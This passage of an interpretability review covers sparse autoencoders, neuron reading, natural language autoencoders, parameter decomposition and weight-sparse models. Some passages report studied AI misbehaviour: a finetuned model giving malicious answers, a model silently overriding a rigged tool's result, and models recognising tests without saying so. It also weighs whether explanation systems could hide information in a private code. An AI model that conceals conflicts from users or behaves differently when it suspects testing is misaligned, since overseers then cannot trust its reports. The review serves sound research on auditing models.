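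Finetuning GPT-4o on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In another 2025 study, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared the strengths of SAE latents before and after this finetuning. Several had grown stronger, including one associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this latent in the original model produced similar misbehaviour, and weakening it in the finetuned model reduced the misbehaviour.

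The steering experiments make this convincing. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues showed that a plausible description can come from a random network or a partly random dictionary, so a description alone is only a hypothesis. Once a researcher has tested the description on new data or by changing the model's behaviour, the finding no longer depends on whether the rest of the dictionary is accurate. A search that doesn't find a concept is much harder to interpret, because the concept may lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct.

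## Can features be read without training a large dictionary?

Because of these limitations of SAEs, researchers have looked for methods that don't need a large dictionary. They have tried reading the subject model's own neurons, translating its activations into ordinary text, splitting up its weights, and training models that are easier to read from the start. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from the people who developed them.

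### Reading the neurons

A researcher can read a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it and working out what they have in common. This requires no dictionary training and introduces no reconstruction error, because the model already computes its neurons' activity. Early results were discouraging. Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in their one-layer model on a scale that went up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0.

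In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire attributes the apparent messiness of neural networks mostly to poor tools and fixable faults in early models. He attributes most of the remaining neurons that seem to do several jobs to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends during training from one concept to related ones, and from those to others. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think unrelated patterns had been packed into it. If Cammarata is right, a researcher can read such a chain without first separating features in superposition.

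Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from the image classifier Inception v1. When he first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. He then retrained it with newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and judged 99–100% of those neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while the large versions had neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition results from having too few neurons, the small versions should have mixed more unrelated concepts, but they did not.

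For language models, he offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that counts neuron "poles", since each neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. Hindustan Times also gives a figure for GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata's team at OpenAI studied in 2023.

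| Audit | Share of neurons that passed | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% | Interpretable by the team's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of a random sample of 500 | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

As thezvi points out, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The 2023 project scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity on individual tokens. A neuron can have one main function and still fail that test if the description doesn't predict when the neuron is weakly active. The 1.7% and 70% figures both come from audits of GPT-2 XL, so the increase must be due to better tools, better descriptions or a looser criterion, but nobody has separated their effects.

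Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criterion is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he found the work interesting but said several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him, and that it did not significantly change the big picture.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity to include. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to things like other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool also listed some "unrelated" jobs for it, but many of these were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool couldn't detect because it only used earlier text. In another model, a neuron responded to "pr", to some Bengali text and to apparently random strings in web addresses. He decoded the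 strings and found that they contained words with "pr".

These examples show that careful reading can reveal connections that a quick reading misses, but it might also lead a determined reader to see connections that don't exist. To test the criterion, researchers could mix examples from two unrelated neurons and measure how often the same procedure finds one main job. They could also test the descriptions on new text, as they already do for latents.

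Other objections concern how much researchers could learn from a readable neuron. Nanda worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless meaning may do something quite different in combination with others. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be right, since naming a neuron's main function doesn't explain how the model computes it or what later layers do with it.

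The essay has not been peer reviewed, and the technical paper that should describe the language-model audit in more detail had not yet been published when IBTimes UK covered the dispute. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. The new version makes clear that the neuron he had described as a V-shape detector still detects cats and cars.

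If the neurons turn out to be readable, they meet several of the computational requirements with almost no extra computation. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of its 64 layers, and each neuron writes in a fixed direction to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. Each layer therefore already contains a dictionary five times as wide as the stream. Because this dictionary is part of the model, there is no separate training run that could change it.

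Researchers still have to describe the neurons. The model has about 1.6 million of them, or 3.3 million poles, and even 2–4% of the poles is 65,000 to 130,000 that no one understands. The number of neurons is also fixed, so a researcher who wants a finer division or a rarer concept can't simply add more. Cammarata expects "deception", for example, to consist of many smaller parts. In the most speculative part of his case, he argues that it may be easier to map the whole network first, since each neuron's explanation constrains those of its neighbours, and then measure whatever is of interest. The neurons also cover only the MLP blocks, so reading what the attention blocks write to the residual stream requires another method.

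### Translating activations into text

Latents and neurons both need descriptions before anyone can use them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make the description itself the code. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model:

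1. The verbaliser receives an activation x in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a text about it, called an explanation.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one x came from, reads the explanation and produces an estimate x̂.

Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because choosing a word is a discrete step that gradients can't pass through. For the open models in the study, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and each receives a reward of −‖x − x̂‖². If two explanations lead to errors of 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

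If both parts start as plain copies of the subject model, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never seen an activation in its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train both parts first on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. This is enough to explain 30–40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raises the share to 60–80%, and each tenfold increase in training steps adds about the same amount. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says that the explanations also become more informative as reconstruction improves.

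The reconstruction loss doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code, for example by storing information in the order of the paragraphs. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. Removing contradictory claims made it much worse, which suggests that even claims that can't all be true help the reconstructor, and that an explanation is better read as a collection of clues than as a consistent account.

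The main evidence that NLAs are useful comes from audits of Anthropic's own models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The NLA explanations for one such transcript kept mentioning Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and later found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

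In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis with SAE latents supported this.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt implied that even numbers would be rewarded. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations made odd answers more common.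 The second test is better because the edit doesn't include the numbers the model then writes.

They also looked for evaluation awareness, meaning that a model represents a situation as a test without saying so. A language model graded the explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation showed such awareness. It agreed with two researchers on 97% of the 186 explanations they graded by hand. The method flagged test transcripts more often than transcripts of real use, and making a test more realistic reduced the rate. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Automated auditors with an NLA were also better than those without one at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, even when the auditors had no access to its training data.

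The explanations also contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which did not fall during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

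These checks work only for claims about the text, which anyone can read. A claim that the model "believes" it is being tested can't be checked this way, so it needs support from an experiment. Some of the evaluations are also easy to pass without looking inside the model. A language model given only the original text would probably do well on all five tasks the researchers used to measure how informative explanations are.

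An NLA doesn't need one latent per concept, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of features. For an 8-billion-parameter subject model with the NLA two thirds of the way through, the verbaliser and reconstructor would together have about 13 billion parameters, compared with 137 billion for the dictionary in our budget. An NLA might also handle rare concepts better, because the verbaliser can already express them in words and doesn't need to learn a separate direction for each.

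Encoding an activation, however, takes much more compute with an NLA than with a dictionary. Writing a 200-token explanation takes about 3 × 10¹² operations, more than 20 times as many as encoding the activation with 16.8 million latents. Explaining 100 million tokens for a single layer would take more compute than training Llama Scope-sized dictionaries for all 32 residual-stream sites. An NLA must also write each explanation one token at a time. NLAs are therefore better suited to studying a few transcripts closely than to continuously monitoring a model in use.

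Strictly speaking, an NLA doesn't disentangle features either, because it describes the activation as a whole and doesn't give each concept's direction or strength. Editing an explanation can produce a direction, however. The verbaliser samples its text at random, so the wording varies, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues averaged over five explanations in one steering experiment. An independent researcher, Chalnev, arrived at a similar method at about the same time, but the audits come from Anthropic. The company has released training code and NLAs for open models, which should make independent tests easier.

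### Splitting up the weights

A dictionary of activations shows what a model represents at one point in the network, but not how the model computed it. Parameter decomposition studies that computation by trying to write the model's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which matter for any one input.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used gradients to estimate which parts mattered most for an input, then trained those few to reproduce the model's output. This worked on toy models but can't scale, because every part is as large as the whole model. Splitting a model with 28 million weights into 10,000 parts would require 280 billion numbers.

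Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Goodfire dates to June 2025, uses much smaller parts. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of subcomponents

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … ,

where each term reads one direction vᵢ from its input and writes one direction uᵢ to its output. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations on features in superposition.

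A small network then predicts the causal importance gᵢ of each subcomponent for each token, a number between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent should make no difference. Training tests this by multiplying each subcomponent by a random number between gᵢ and 1, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or removed, while one with an importance of 1 is left unchanged. The output should hardly change, whatever the random numbers are. Another term in the loss pushes the importances towards zero, so that the method uses as few subcomponents as possible.

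This test has no equivalent for SAEs, and varying the numbers separately makes it stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5, so the method has to treat both as important.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversarial version of the method, VPD, with two additions. VPD searches for the most damaging numbers by gradient ascent as well as drawing them at random, and it penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens. In a simplified form, the penalty for a subcomponent that matters on N tokens in a batch is N log₂(1 + N). If one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs on 500 tokens each, its penalty is about 9,970. Two separate subcomponents would have a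 combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. However, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents still did two unrelated jobs.

VPD was applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. It split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were used at all and on average 205 mattered for a given token. Previously, the largest model anyone had tried to decompose with these methods was GPT-2 Small, and they had tried only one of its layers.

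The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents. The last column gives the fraction of pretraining the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Subcomponents used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random weakening of the unimportant ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
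| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures with the 10% that OpenAI reported for its GPT-4 dictionary, which replaced the activations of only one layer. VPD decomposes every layer at once, so matching that figure is encouraging. But the models studied differ greatly in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

The decomposition is much less robust when gradient ascent is used to search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so these subcomponents could together make the predictions worse than uniform guessing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness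 isn't necessarily desirable, but they don't claim to have reached the right level of robustness.

They also compared VPD with transcoders on the model's MLP blocks. With each method's usual training objective, VPD damaged the model's predictions less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although VPD damaged predictions less under conditions it had not been trained for. They report that VPD's parts were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and less prone to feature splitting.

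Parameter decomposition has its clearest advantage in the attention blocks, which have been hard to decompose with the tools used on MLPs. Many subcomponents there spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only fragments. In the second layer, for instance, one subcomponent responds to certain forms of "to be" and works with another to detect phrases like "it is". Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will use parameter decomposition for attention, rely on the natural sparsity of the MLPs, and study the residual stream with a method that finds subspaces.

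The memory requirement looks manageable. The 38,912 subcomponents contain between 60 and 150 million numbers, depending on which matrices they belong to, which is two to five times as many as the weights they decompose. At the same ratio, decomposing an entire 8-billion-parameter model would require 17 to 42 billion numbers, far fewer than the dictionary for a single layer in our budget. No one knows whether the ratio would hold, since a larger model may need proportionally more subcomponents.

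Training compute is a bigger obstacle. An SAE can be trained on stored activations, but VPD has to run the whole subject model with altered weights, and each step of its adversarial search adds another forward and backward pass. All of the evidence at this scale comes from VPD's developers, who used a model more than a hundred times smaller than those in Llama Scope and thousands of times smaller than the largest models on which SAEs have been trained.

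### Training models with sparse weights

The remaining approach changes the model being studied instead of the tool used to study it. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and other OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained.

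Sparse weights make features in superposition hard to read. If a feature is spread over 100 coordinates of the residual stream, a neuron needs 100 non-zero weights to read it properly. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions and one weight in a thousand is non-zero, the average neuron has about four. A feature that occupies a single coordinate needs only one, so sparsity pushes training to keep features separate.

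The OpenAI team tested this on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The part that remained was on average about 16 times smaller than the part that remained in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. In the quotation mark task, the team could follow the whole computation without a dictionary. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another tells single from double marks, and an attention head then carries the answer to the end of the string.

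At a fixed size, sparser weights make a model easier to understand but worse at predicting text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but the team had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They estimated that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are built for dense matrices and gain little from scattered zeros.

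Training a dictionary takes much less compute than training a weight-sparse model. We estimated earlier that very wide dictionaries for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take about a quarter of its pretraining compute with ideal sparse kernels. Training a weight-sparse replacement for the same model would take at least 400 times as much compute as those dictionaries, and the replacement would also need extra compute every time someone used it.

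Interpreting a sparse model also explains only that model, and the models people most want to understand are existing dense ones. The OpenAI team has tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with maps that translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. In a few early experiments, changing an interpretable part of the sparse model had the expected effect on the dense one. But the sparse model only approximates the dense one, so reconstruction error is again a problem.
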